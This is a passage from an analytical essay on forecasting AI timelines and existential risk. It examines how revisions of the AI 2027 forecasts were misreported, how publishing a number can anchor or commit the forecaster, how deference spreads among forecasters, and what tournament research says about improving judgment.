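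The combined effect is easiest to see by filling in the steps between 2027 and 2034:

| Figure | Date | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's modal year, April 2025 | 2027 | – |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI, April 2025 | 2028 | A median instead of a mode |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI, January 2026 | December 2030 | He changed his mind |
| Model's date for superintelligence with Lifland's parameters | 2034 | Another person's assumptions, a later milestone, and a model output instead of an all-things-considered forecast |

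Kokotajlo's change of mind accounts for about two and a half of the seven years. About one year comes from switching from a mode to a median, and the rest comes from the last row.

The Independent mentioned a delay of about three years, which is close to the real change, but its readers could not have worked that out from the dates beside it. The article also quoted Kokotajlo's remark that his group's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication, but did not give the old median. Kokotajlo's group accepted part of the blame, saying the comparison was tricky because they had not reported their old medians or new mode very prominently.

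Sympathetic readers made a similar mistake. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* credits Kokotajlo with moving his median from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication. He had made that change two months before publication, and the launch announcement mentioned it. So hostility or haste can't fully explain the newspapers' mistake.

Kokotajlo's critics were right that his forecast had moved, but wrong about how far. In April 2025, his median implied a wait of a little over three years for AGI. Nine months later, it implied a wait of almost five, a change large enough to matter to anyone who had made plans around the first figure.

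### A year in the title

Some of the group's allies thought it had caused the trouble itself. In a forum discussion, one critic complained that the title *AI 2027* attracted attention in the short term but would damage the group's credibility once 2027 came. Another participant thought the title was too close to hype but wasn't sure whether the title or the scenario was at fault.

Kokotajlo answered with the results of an internal survey the team had used to choose the name. His first choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like", echoing his 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*. His second was "Crunchtime 2027" and his third was "What Superintelligence Looks Like". In hindsight, he thought only the third would have been an improvement. Someone then pointed out that the web address proposed for it, superintelligence2027.com, also included the year.

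Others defended the title. One argued that no alternative would have attracted as much attention. Another doubted that the title would matter in the end, because nobody would criticize the authors over the year if AI was obviously transforming the world by the end of 2027, and if it wasn't, they would have been criticized even if they had called the scenario "AI 2029."

The year was also hard to change once the authors had written a story around it. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland said that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. He said the team wrote a second ending partly because a single one might have made them look more confident than they were. By late January 2026, the authors had added a paragraph to the foreword about their uncertainty.

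The critics seem right that the title encouraged the misreading, since many more people see a title than read a foreword. It is harder to say whether the title was a mistake overall, because attracting attention was much of its purpose. But someone keeping a personal log isn't competing for readers and has little reason to name it after a year.

### The move back

In April 2026, when Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier again, the AI Futures Project subtitled the announcement "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" One reader thanked them, and another asked why the two men's forecasts differed. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) covered the group's next essay, which called for slowing the race to superintelligence, and included an interview with Kokotajlo and his coauthor Thomas Larsen. The winter's mockery had evidently not ended their access to a national news outlet.

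The November revision was much larger and drew a much larger response. The table compares reader reactions to four posts on the AI Futures Project's blog.

| Post | Direction of the forecasts | Likes | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025: new model | Later than in April 2025 | 170 | 49 |
| January 27, 2026: correction | No new forecast | 48 | 10 |
| August 16, 2026: regular update | Slightly earlier | 118 | 27 |
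| November 10, 2026: response to METR | Much earlier | 318 | 101 |

The November post got about twice as many likes and comments as the December one. This isn't good evidence that readers prefer shorter timelines, because the November change was bigger and followed a widely discussed report, Lifland and colleagues combined it with a call for an industry-wide pause, and the blog may have had more subscribers by then. The response to the correction is more informative. The correction got fewer than a third as many likes as the announcement, which the newspapers had misread, and presumably reached only a small fraction of those newspapers' readers.

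The press also treated admissions of error differently in winter and fall. In January, eWeek took the later dates as a cue to "reel in the panic", treating the forecasters' error as a reason to ignore them. On November 19, the defense news site Defense One ran *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), whose headline began with an expert's confession and continued with the news that superintelligent AI might arrive the following year. Here the confession made the new warning more alarming and became a reason to listen to the forecasters.

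The updates drew criticism in November too, but it was about the evidence and how fast people updated. Mowshowitz thought many people should have updated months earlier, but he also worried that some were now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He wrote that past failed predictions were not what mattered.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thought people were updating too quickly. METR's report covered the automation of AI research, but people with long timelines usually doubt a later step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that outperforms experts at almost everything, because that step may require data from fields where data is hard to collect. The report had no findings about that step, so someone who expected progress to stall there had no reason to update. Tadepalli also suspected that Anthropic's acceleration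 came from computing power for experiments as well as AI assistance.

Tadepalli had recently published an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings. In his later post, he said he had become less and less comfortable with the position he had endorsed.

Admitting a change of view probably hurts a forecaster most when it proves an opponent right. The loudest critics of Kokotajlo's revision in the winter were people whose own position it seemed to support. Whether a new date is earlier or later doesn't fully explain how the public reacts.

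By contrast, the writer Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for the hype of AI executives. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed his numbers for the end of 2026 and found that they had been too low. That admits an error, but it also implies that his accusers were even further off. Cotra (2026) was in a similar position when she gave up on a forecast ten months before it was due, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. A skeptic who moved toward earlier dates would be in Kokotajlo's position, and would probably have a harder time than Todd or Cotra.

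### What experiments suggest

Psychologists have studied how people judge someone who turns out to be wrong, though mostly in science. *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* describes research in which people overestimated how much being wrong in public would hurt their reputation. They also wrongly expected others to think badly of them for admitting the error. The paper applies this idea to scientists who vehemently defend a finding that other researchers have failed to reproduce, and who may be trying to avoid a loss of respect that mostly would not occur.

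*Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, a survey study, reached a compatible conclusion. When respondents had to choose, they valued certain and reproducible results above exciting ones. They also read about a "Researcher X" who had published an interesting result, and rated this person on scales from −6 to +6, with 0 for the average researcher. The mean rating was −0.03 for ability and −0.26 for ethics. Publishing an interesting result therefore earned X no credit by itself, and the ratings could still change a lot depending on what X did next.

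These findings should encourage a forecaster who is afraid to publish a revision, but they apply only partly to probabilities. A scientist who accepts a failed replication is admitting that a claim was probably false, but a forecaster who moves a median from 2028 to 2030 may have made no mistake, since even a perfectly coherent person's median shifts as evidence comes in. In principle, the revision should therefore hurt the forecaster's reputation less, but readers who took "2028" as a promise will think the forecaster broke it.

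The survey respondents also had nothing to gain from their verdict on an imaginary researcher, whereas Marcus was in a public dispute with the people he was judging. Scientists and the people who follow them tend to accept, at least officially, that evidence should change minds, but voters, investors or employees may prefer a leader who holds steady. The survey results are therefore a better guide to colleagues' reactions than to press coverage.

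### What the reviser gains

When Cotra published her shorter timelines in 2022, one forum reader called the post "useful and virtuous" and thanked her for using so many specific numbers. The reader said they lacked the knowledge, courage or virtue to be as explicit.

The same reader used those numbers to point out a possible flaw, a surprisingly steep drop in the yearly chance of transformative AI after 2040. Cotra's cumulative probability rose from 35% by 2036 to 50% by 2040, or 3.75 percentage points a year, but by only one point a year over the next decade. Cotra granted that her numbers would probably shift if she reflected more. But she defended some decline, because spending on AI was growing at an unsustainable rate and progress should slow when that growth did. If she had written only "my timelines have gotten shorter," she would not have received the praise or this criticism.

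The AI Futures Project got even more detailed help from a critic who writes as Titotal, who published a long technical critique of its 2025 timelines model. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it was published. He disagreed with much of it but promised several changes. *analyzing a critique of the ai 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that publishing a wrong answer at length and then listening to the responses is how one gets thoughtful criticism. Few people would put that much work into correcting a vague forecast.

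A good record of past forecasts can also soften the reaction to a revision. The eWeek article that described the authors as backpedaling also credited Kokotajlo with foreseeing the chatbot boom in his 2021 scenario, which was still online, with its date, where reporters could find it.

For people who expect AI to be dangerous, moving a forecast later can be a relief. Kokotajlo told forum readers that it had been "really nice, psychologically" to see his timelines lengthen, after several years in which they had not.

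People who state explicit forecasts open themselves to criticism that vague people avoid. In another forum dispute, a commenter defended Cotra against a critic who, the commenter said, kept calling people who had once believed in 2050 timelines fools. The critic apparently thought the honest answer had been "I don't know". The commenter replied that the critic had implied dates around 2028 to 2030, through a bet and a remark about children not living to see kindergarten. If AI capable of destroying humanity arrived after 2037, those implied forecasts would be worse than Cotra's explicit ones. But the commenter had to reconstruct the critic's forecast from hints to make this comparison, while anyone could look up Cotra's.

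### Ways to lower the cost

The group has tried several remedies since the January articles. Its correction included Kokotajlo's full probability distribution and a graph of both men's medians going back to 2018. The group also changed the website's default so that visitors see Kokotajlo's parameters first. The regular updates that Lifland and colleagues plan also make each change look more routine and less like an admission of error. A reader commenting on the correction suggested adopting "words of estimative probability", a fixed vocabulary for degrees of likelihood. That might stop people from mistaking a possibility for a confident prediction, but it would not help them tell a mode from a median.

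No one appears to have compared how similar revisions are received with and without these measures, so there is little evidence on how well they work. At least one writer repeated the old error long after the correction. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reported on October 12 that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January. Both dates were wrong, and he had since moved his forecasts earlier twice. The article appeared on a minor AI news site, so it doesn't show that the error is still common, but it does show that someone who doesn't consult an author's detailed public history can still misreport it.

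Every update since the group adopted the plan has moved its dates earlier, so regular updating has not yet been tested on the hardest case, a move to later dates. The practice may well make such a move less embarrassing, but nobody will know until the group has to announce one.

The easiest precaution is probably to put the old and new values of the same quantity together in the first sentence of the announcement, so that a reporter in a hurry can copy that sentence and get the story right. Kokotajlo could have written in January, "My median for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything was 2028 when we published *AI 2027*, and it is now December 2030."

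## How publishing a number affects the author's next number

Putting the old and new values in one sentence helps reporters, but it requires the author to look up the old value, which may pull the new estimate toward it. When Greenblatt posted his revised timelines, he called the risk of anchoring himself a "serious downside" of leaving a record. He thought that if he was updating as much as he should, his numbers would "slide around a bunch" and be somewhat incoherent. One reader suggested that he report back about once a year, which would make him accountable to an audience and also have him look at his old number again.

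### Anchoring on one's own entries

In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman generated a random number between 0 and 100 and asked people whether the United Nations had more African members than that. The number affected people's estimates of how many there were. In *Preferences for Consistency*, Falk and Zimmermann (2011) distinguish this effect from the pressure to agree with one's own earlier statements. An old log entry could have both effects, because the author sees the number and also chose it.

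Unlike a random number, an old entry sums up the evidence the author had at the time. Most of that evidence still counts, so a sensible new estimate will often be close to the old one. Anchoring means staying closer to the old number than the evidence justifies.

Suppose the evidence now supports a p(doom) of 20%, the last entry was 10%, and each new entry lands halfway between the previous entry and the number the evidence supports. The next three entries will be 15%, 17.5% and 18.75%. On these assumptions anchoring mostly causes delay, and the delay depends on how often the author writes. Someone who updates quarterly gets within about a point of 20% in nine months, but someone who updates every January needs three years. (The pull may well be stronger when the last entry is only three months old, so quarterly updating probably helps less than this.)

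Effort also seems to matter. In *Sticky Models*, Grass, Schirmer and Siemers (2025) gave people data on a few predictive variables at a time and watched how they revised their explanations. The final explanations stayed close to ones people had formed when they had seen only some of the variables, but this effect was significant only among participants who put less effort, measured by time, into revising than into forming their first explanation. A forecaster who spends a week on a first entry and ten minutes on each update likewise risks staying close to the first number.

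### Commitment

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, tested how much writing down a judgment reduces the influence of other people's opinions on it. Students at New York University had the easy task of saying which of three lines matched a fourth. In the anonymous version, each student sat behind a partition and saw lights that supposedly showed three other people's answers. The experimenters controlled the lights and showed three identical wrong answers on 24 of the 36 trials.

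Some students wrote their own answer down before they saw the lights. The table shows how often they then went along with the error.

| What the student did with the first judgment | Students | Average errors |
|---|---|---|
| Did not write it down | 13 | 5.92 |
| Wrote it on an erasable pad and wiped it after each trial | 11 | 3.90 |
| Wrote it on an unsigned sheet that nobody would collect | 11 | 1.37 |
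| Wrote it on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 13 | 1.38 |

Students stuck to their answers as firmly after writing them on an unsigned sheet as on a signed one. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that writing in ink made students feel that others could see their answers, even though the students threw the unsigned sheets away themselves. The erasable pad removed that feeling and had a weaker effect. If they were right, a private belief log will feel partly public to the person who keeps it.

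Commitment helped in this experiment because the students had seen correctly and the group was wrong. It can do harm when the new information is good. Falk and Zimmermann tested that case by asking 54 people to estimate the number of peas in a bowl, paying up to €10 for accuracy. Twenty-eight of them wrote down a first estimate, which an experimenter recorded. The rest looked at the bowl for about as long without writing anything. Everyone then learned that an earlier group's average estimate was 2,615, and gave a final answer. The bowl held 3,000 peas, and only five of the 28 first estimates were closer than that average.

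Most of them would therefore have gained by moving to the earlier group's average, but only 28% ended within about 300 peas of it, compared with 54% of those who had written nothing. Their final answers were also 512 peas further from the truth on average. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment was small and the answers varied widely. *Information Processing and Commitment* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2018) again reports that writing down a first estimate substantially reduces the accuracy of final beliefs. In 2011 Falk and Zimmermann had emphasized the wish to look strong and competent, mainly to other people. By 2018 they thought an internal desire to act consistently explained the findings well, which is another reason to doubt that keeping estimates private solves the problem.

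Unlike the number of peas in a bowl, AI changes. Falk and Zimmermann note that when circumstances have clearly changed, sticking to an old position can look rigid or even stupid, so people who change their minds take care to point out what is new. An AI forecaster can nearly always point to a new model. This makes revision easier, but it may also distort the reasons in the log, since "the new model surprised me" is more comfortable to write than "my argument last year was bad".

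In another of their experiments, people estimated how many times the letter "e" appeared in each of two texts, knowing that the number was the same in both. In one version, an observer would see only how far apart each person's two estimates were, then choose which of two people got a third task that paid €10. Three quarters of observers chose the more consistent person. The estimators evidently expected this, since their two estimates differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 when nobody was choosing.

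People who were more consistent were also more accurate when nobody was observing them. That relationship essentially disappeared under observation, because people who were guessing repeated their first number. A steady public p(doom) is similarly ambiguous, since it could come from someone with a well-founded view or from someone who knows that readers admire steadiness.

Professional forecasters also show signs of commitment to their earlier forecasts. Beshears and Milkman (2011), in *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?*, studied analysts' forecasts of company earnings from 1990 to 2008. In their example, most analysts expect a company to earn $1.00 a share in the first quarter, one analyst expects $1.10, and the company earns $0.90. A typical analyst might then lower the forecast for the rest of the year by six cents, while the analyst who expected $1.10 might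 lower it by only one cent. They found this pattern after allowing for the size of each analyst's error. The stubborn analysts would have been more accurate if they had revised as much as their colleagues, so they were probably not relying on better private information.

Stubbornness doesn't seem to have helped analysts' careers either, since more stubborn analysts tended to rank lower in an annual client survey that predicts pay. But all these analysts had published forecasts, so the study can't separate the effect of publishing from the effect of holding an unusual view. The study suggests that the risk is greatest for an AI forecaster who held an unusual view and has just turned out to be wrong.

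### Answering to an audience

Having to justify an opinion can reduce bias, have no effect on it or make it worse, although people often assume that it makes them think harder. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the research on when each of these happens. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had helped run one of the more informative experiments.

For that experiment, reported in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they didn't know. Participants wrote out their thoughts either before or after they marked their positions, and coders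 scored the thoughts for complexity. Someone who only called capital punishment barbaric would score low, while someone who wanted to punish terrible crimes but worried about executing the innocent would score higher.

People who knew the other person's views tended to shift toward them. People who didn't know, and hadn't yet taken a position, thought in more complex ways and tried to anticipate objections. Those who had already taken a position mostly justified it. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that when people have to answer for something they can't undo, they put most of their effort into defending it, which makes them "more extreme and more rigid".

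City Ethics' *Summer Reading* lists three conditions under which Tetlock found that accountability encourages open-minded thought. Before they form an opinion, people must learn that they will have to explain themselves. They must not know what the audience thinks, and they must believe that it is well informed and cares about accuracy. Someone who keeps a public log of AI forecasts probably meets the last condition. But they usually know what their readers think, especially on a forum where most people worry about AI, and after the first entry they have an earlier position to defend.

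An author can't undo last year's number but doesn't have to repeat it, and knows before the next quarter's evidence arrives that another entry will be due. Authors may therefore think more carefully when readers ask whether today's number is well reasoned than when readers ask them to defend the old one. This is an inference from an experiment about political opinions, which have no agreed right answer, and the researchers measured how complex people's thoughts were, not whether their beliefs were correct. Tetlock's summary, quoted in The Atlantic, is that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment and only specialized, carefully designed ones help.

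### Deference among forecasters

A published number also influences other people, whose numbers can then influence its author. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey that asked forum users to name the people they deferred to most. The 91 respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky (an early writer on AI risk) and Holden Karnofsky came next.

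The survey was open to anyone, so the respondents may not be typical even of forum users. They also decided for themselves what counted as an independent view, and some may have preferred to say they had one. Clarke and McCaffary thought some of the people named had highly correlated views, so they grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together.

These leading figures also defer to others. Cotra later wrote that she deferred heavily on timelines to Greenblatt and to engineers like him at METR and Redwood Research, because they understood the arguments as well as she did and had much more practical experience with AI. In August 2026 Kokotajlo deferred partly to Lifland and Greenblatt on how fast coding uplift was growing. In his history for the AI Futures Project, Lifland suggests that he may have moved to earlier dates by January 2024 partly because he was still adjusting to an update of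 Cotra's, and he attributes his next move partly to the people he was spending time with. A reader who averaged the forecasts of Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland would therefore count some of Greenblatt's opinions more than once.

A small invented example shows how much this can matter. Ana, Ben and Chloe work out separately how long they expect to wait for some AI milestone. Their medians are 2, 6 and 10 years. They publish these, read one another's entries and publish again a few weeks later, with no new evidence, using the rule

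new entry = ½ × own last entry + ½ × average of the other two people's last entries

For Ana's second entry this gives ½ × 2 + ½ × 8 = 5 years. Then they do it once more.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Gap between Ana and Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First entries | 2 years | 6 years | 10 years | 8 years |
| Second entries | 5 years | 6 years | 7 years | 2 years |
| Third entries | 5.75 years | 6 years | 6.25 years | 6 months |

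The average is six years in every round. Its standard error, which measures how far chance variation between estimates could have shifted the average, is about 2.3 years when calculated from the first entries. A reader who treated the third entries as three independent estimates would calculate a standard error of less than two months, although nobody has learned anything about AI in between. By the third round, Ana is also deferring partly to herself, since a quarter of Ben's second entry came from her first number.

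If the three are equally well informed, six years is a better guess than two or ten, so Ana and Chloe improved their numbers by deferring. But it would be a mistake to read their agreement as confirmation, and Ana could make that mistake as easily as any reader. She might see Chloe come down from ten years to seven and conclude that the evidence for a short wait is getting stronger.

Working as a team can add social pressure to this. In another version of their experiment, Deutsch and Gerard offered theater tickets to every member of the groups that made the fewest errors. The average number of errors rose from 5.92 to 12.47, even though the prize should have given the students more reason to trust their eyes. Seven of the fifteen students mentioned feeling an obligation to the others. Unlike those students, forecasters who publish together have information to share, but they may still find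 it awkward to be the only person whose number spoils a shared announcement.

### Countermeasures

The simplest precaution against anchoring is to make a new estimate before looking at the old entry, but most people can remember their own p(doom). Probabilities for four fixed dates, or for the separate steps of an argument, are harder to remember, so an author who estimates those is less likely to anchor on the old numbers.

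The AI Futures Project's forecasters did something similar in August 2026. They tried to choose their model's inputs without looking at the dates it would produce, in case they were unconsciously steering toward their existing views. Lifland made one exception and looked at a simplified model's results before choosing his inputs for coding uplift. Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of setting up the model gave him almost the same date for the Automated Coder, although he had guessed the inputs without doing the arithmetic. That makes deliberate steering less likely. But he chose all the inputs himself, and a general feeling that AI is moving fast could have influenced every one of them.

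After making a fresh estimate, the author should compare it with the old one and try to explain any difference. The old number is still useful because fresh estimates vary with mood. If an author's estimates have a standard deviation of five points when nothing has changed, the average of two independent estimates has a standard deviation of only about 3.5. So if the old entry was 15%, the new estimate is 24%, and the author can't find a reason for the rise, something near 20% is a better entry than either.

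Making a fresh estimate doesn't remove the author's commitment to the earlier one, since they still know they took a position. The pea experiment suggests reading important new evidence before writing anything down. But an author who does this can't later show how much the evidence changed their mind, and is less protected against a persuasive speaker who is wrong. Recording an estimate before a persuasive talk therefore still makes sense, but it is better to read a careful set of measurements before recording one.

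Keeping a private log beside the public one may free an author from the pressure of an audience, but the results with the unsigned sheet suggest that it won't do much to reduce commitment to earlier numbers. Wiping the pad reduced commitment more, but an author can't erase the entries and still keep a log. An author could instead seal each private entry and open it only after writing the next one. Neither Deutsch and Gerard nor Falk and Zimmermann tested that, and knowing that the entry still exists might be enough to keep the author committed to it.

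The private log is more useful for detecting the influence of readers. In the same interview with Government Executive, Tetlock describes "elastic-band" shifts, in which people move toward an audience's view and snap back when the audience has gone. If an author publishes 25% but wrote 12% in the private log that morning, the author has found such a shift, or at least a difference to explain. The author should then correct the public entry, because otherwise readers will keep relying on a number the author doesn't believe.

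The remedy for deference is to publish one's view before adjusting it toward other people's, which is roughly what Greenblatt does. He wrote in a footnote to a forum comment about timelines that he usually gives probabilities closer to his view before deference, to avoid "deference cascades". Deferring would make his distribution a bit wider and its median later. He added that he can't fully separate his own view from deference because his views come from talking to many different people.

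In the example, this practice would keep the entries at 2, 6 and 10 years, and any reader could calculate the average and see how uncertain it was. But someone who read only Ana's entry would get a worse forecast than she could have given, so it is better to publish both numbers and label them. Recording the earlier view also helps if Ana publishes only the adjusted one. If all three forecasters started each update from their original views, rather than their last published entries, before averaging in the others, their third entries would be 4.25, 6 and 7.75 years. The gap between the lowest and highest entries would then settle at a little over three years instead of shrinking to zero.

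An author can also name the people behind the adjustment. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, recommends this and thinks it would help with p(doom) too. But people may not know when they are deferring. A commenter on the post argued that when an expert gives technical reasons for a date, listeners may think they are weighing the reasons when they are actually trusting the expert. Clarke admitted to having done this often. Authors can check for this by asking whether the same argument would have moved their number as far if a stranger had made it. Clarke also suggests that people who find they have no view of their own say so, and add that they don't know whom to defer to.

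## Whether keeping a log improves later judgment

Keeping a written log protects people from hindsight bias, but it may also commit them to old estimates, so it could make their later forecasts better or worse. A direct test would randomly assign some people to keep a log and others to keep none, then compare how well the two groups forecast. Nobody appears to have published such a trial of prediction logs or decision journals, on AI risk or any other subject.

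Researchers have tested practices that often accompany a log, such as feedback on accuracy and training in probability, rather than the log itself. The comparison group usually gave forecasts too, so the results show what feedback or training adds to recording forecasts, but provide little evidence about whether recording them improves judgment on its own.

### Feedback

The closest thing to a direct trial is *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* (Doussau, Kane and colleagues, 2023), which randomly assigned 148 cancer specialists to receive feedback or not. The feedback group predicted the outcomes of five recently completed clinical trials and then learned how accurate they had been. Both groups then predicted whether ongoing trials would succeed, making 1,217 forecasts about 25 trials. The average Brier score was 0.21 with feedback and 0.22 without,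 a difference that chance could easily explain.

This is a weak negative result. The confidence intervals around the two averages imply that feedback could have improved the score by as much as 0.035 or worsened it by about 0.015. Five forecasts are also very little practice, and both groups were already well calibrated, so feedback had few errors to correct.

Longer programs have done better. In 1980 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people 45 minutes of training in calibration, followed by 22 hour-long testing sessions. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) describes this study and a later one with six two-hour sessions. Both showed some benefit, but it faded with time and carried over only partly to other tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that nearly all the learning came after the first round of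 feedback. If forecasting AI works the same way, people will learn more from the first calibration table they draw up from their log than from all the later ones. But participants in the 1980 study got feedback within days, while someone who forecasts AI may wait a year for enough outcomes to fill a table.

George Benson and Dilek Önkal found in 1992 that showing forecasters how well calibrated they were improved their calibration, while telling them only what had happened did very little. A person who marks each log entry right or wrong but never adds up the results may therefore learn almost nothing.

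### The Good Judgment Project

The largest body of evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that entered a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Moore and colleagues analyzed three years of its data, which included 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions about world events.

The researchers varied whether people received training and whether they worked in online teams. The training took about an hour and encouraged people to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several opinions, and to use statistical models where they could. It also warned against overconfidence and excessive caution.

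Overall, forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by about three percentage points. Training halved overconfidence over the following year, and training and teamwork together reduced it to one point. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% across four years of the tournament. That would lower a score of 0.22 by 0.013 to 0.024, a difference the cancer trial was too small to detect reliably.

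Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2014 that training, teams and "tracking" each improved forecasting accuracy. Tracking meant putting the best forecasters together in elite teams, not keeping a record.

The untrained forecasters recorded their probabilities on the same website, so recording cannot explain these gains. The participants were also unusually motivated. They were recruited from places such as professional societies and science blogs, completed about two hours of tests and exercises before starting, and were paid only if they stayed all year and made at least 25 forecasts. On average they made more than 170 each. Chang and colleagues reported that people who practiced more were more accurate, but participants chose how much to practice, and the same traits may have led them to both practice more and forecast better.

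An earlier project by Philip Tetlock gives some reason to doubt that recording forecasts is enough to improve judgment. He collected forecasts from political experts over many years. They remained overconfident throughout and were no more accurate in their own fields than dilettantes. Moore and colleagues point out that these experts had no training, no prompt feedback, and little reason to care about their accuracy. Tetlock also kept the records himself, so experts who never reviewed them were not really keeping a log.

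Someone who starts a log will probably also read more about AI, and the extra reading could make them overconfident. In a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp, psychologists who learned more about a patient's life grew more confident in their diagnoses without becoming correspondingly more accurate. As news came in, the tournament forecasters' confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate, but their questions would soon have answers, and they knew that somebody would score their forecasts.

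### Small, frequent updates

In 2020, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues analyzed over 400,000 forecasts from the same tournament to see how forecasters revised their estimates. The most accurate forecasters updated often and in small steps. Less accurate forecasters tended either to repeat their first estimate or to make rare, large changes.

This finding seems to support keeping a log with monthly entries, but the frequent updaters were also more open-minded and looked up more information. Requiring monthly entries from a less curious person wouldn't give them those habits. The evidence on update size is somewhat stronger, because the randomly assigned training made people's updates smaller, which helped explain why it improved their accuracy.

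Small updates also suit questions where news arrives gradually. When METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, forecasters who thought it sound had good reason to make one large revision. Someone who had learned from the tournament to move a few points at a time would have updated too slowly, the same mistake Nordhaus found in economic forecasts.

Forecasting may also change people's attitudes. Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes reported in 2019 that taking part in a forecasting tournament made people more moderate in their political views and in the views they attributed to opponents. That could make arguments about AI more pleasant, but it wouldn't necessarily make anyone's p(doom) more accurate, since the truth may be far from the middle.

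### From next year's questions to this century's

Keeping a log might not make people's p(doom) more accurate, even if it made them better at predicting next year's benchmark scores. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-run events that can stand in for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

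Part of the problem is that the standard forecasting techniques lack clear precedents to draw on. Asking how often similar events have happened works well for elections and ceasefires. For an AI takeover, one person might count past technologies, nearly all of which humanity survived, while another might count species that met a more capable competitor. They would get very different rates, and they couldn't learn which comparison was better from any outcome in the next few years.

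Short-run scores also give people almost no practice with small probabilities. If an event has a 10% chance and a forecaster says 20%, the error adds 0.1² = 0.01 to their expected Brier score. If the chance is 0.1% and the forecaster says 1%, the estimate is ten times too high, but the error adds only 0.009² ≈ 0.00008. Waiting for the outcomes wouldn't help much either. Among 100 independent events, the chance that none happens is 37% if each has a 1% chance and 90% if each has a 0.1% chance. A hundred uneventful forecasts would therefore favor the lower figure by a factor of only about 2.5, even though the difference between 0.1% and 1% matters a great deal when the event is a catastrophe.

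Forecasting habits that work over months may mislead over decades. Most things don't change much in six months, so a forecaster who always predicts the status quo will score well. That strategy is much worse over 75 years, particularly if AI progress is speeding up.

The same doubt now applies to AI forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that they equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how much this skill declines on other kinds of questions.

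### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best available test of whether short-run skill carries over is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast extinction, smaller catastrophes and many nearer events. They wrote out their reasons and debated one another, with rewards for both accuracy and persuasion. They therefore did nearly everything that a good log requires, and also had other participants to criticize their reasoning.

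Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1%, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

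Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for confirming evidence more freely when the outcome is less likely to embarrass them. As support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones. These people also overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts of AI risk. The pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after 2040 should also give extreme forecasts for 2100 and ordinary ones for 2024.

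If the explanation is right, people who log only a p(doom) can still seek out evidence that confirms their view, and adding forecasts that resolve soon might make them less likely to do so.

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The table shows the average probability that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

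| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, though the experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. This does not show that the experts' views on AI risk deserve more weight, because they also expected faster change in climate technology, and there it made them less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts expected machines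 to remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Over all 38 questions the groups were about equally accurate. A different mix of questions could have made either one look better.

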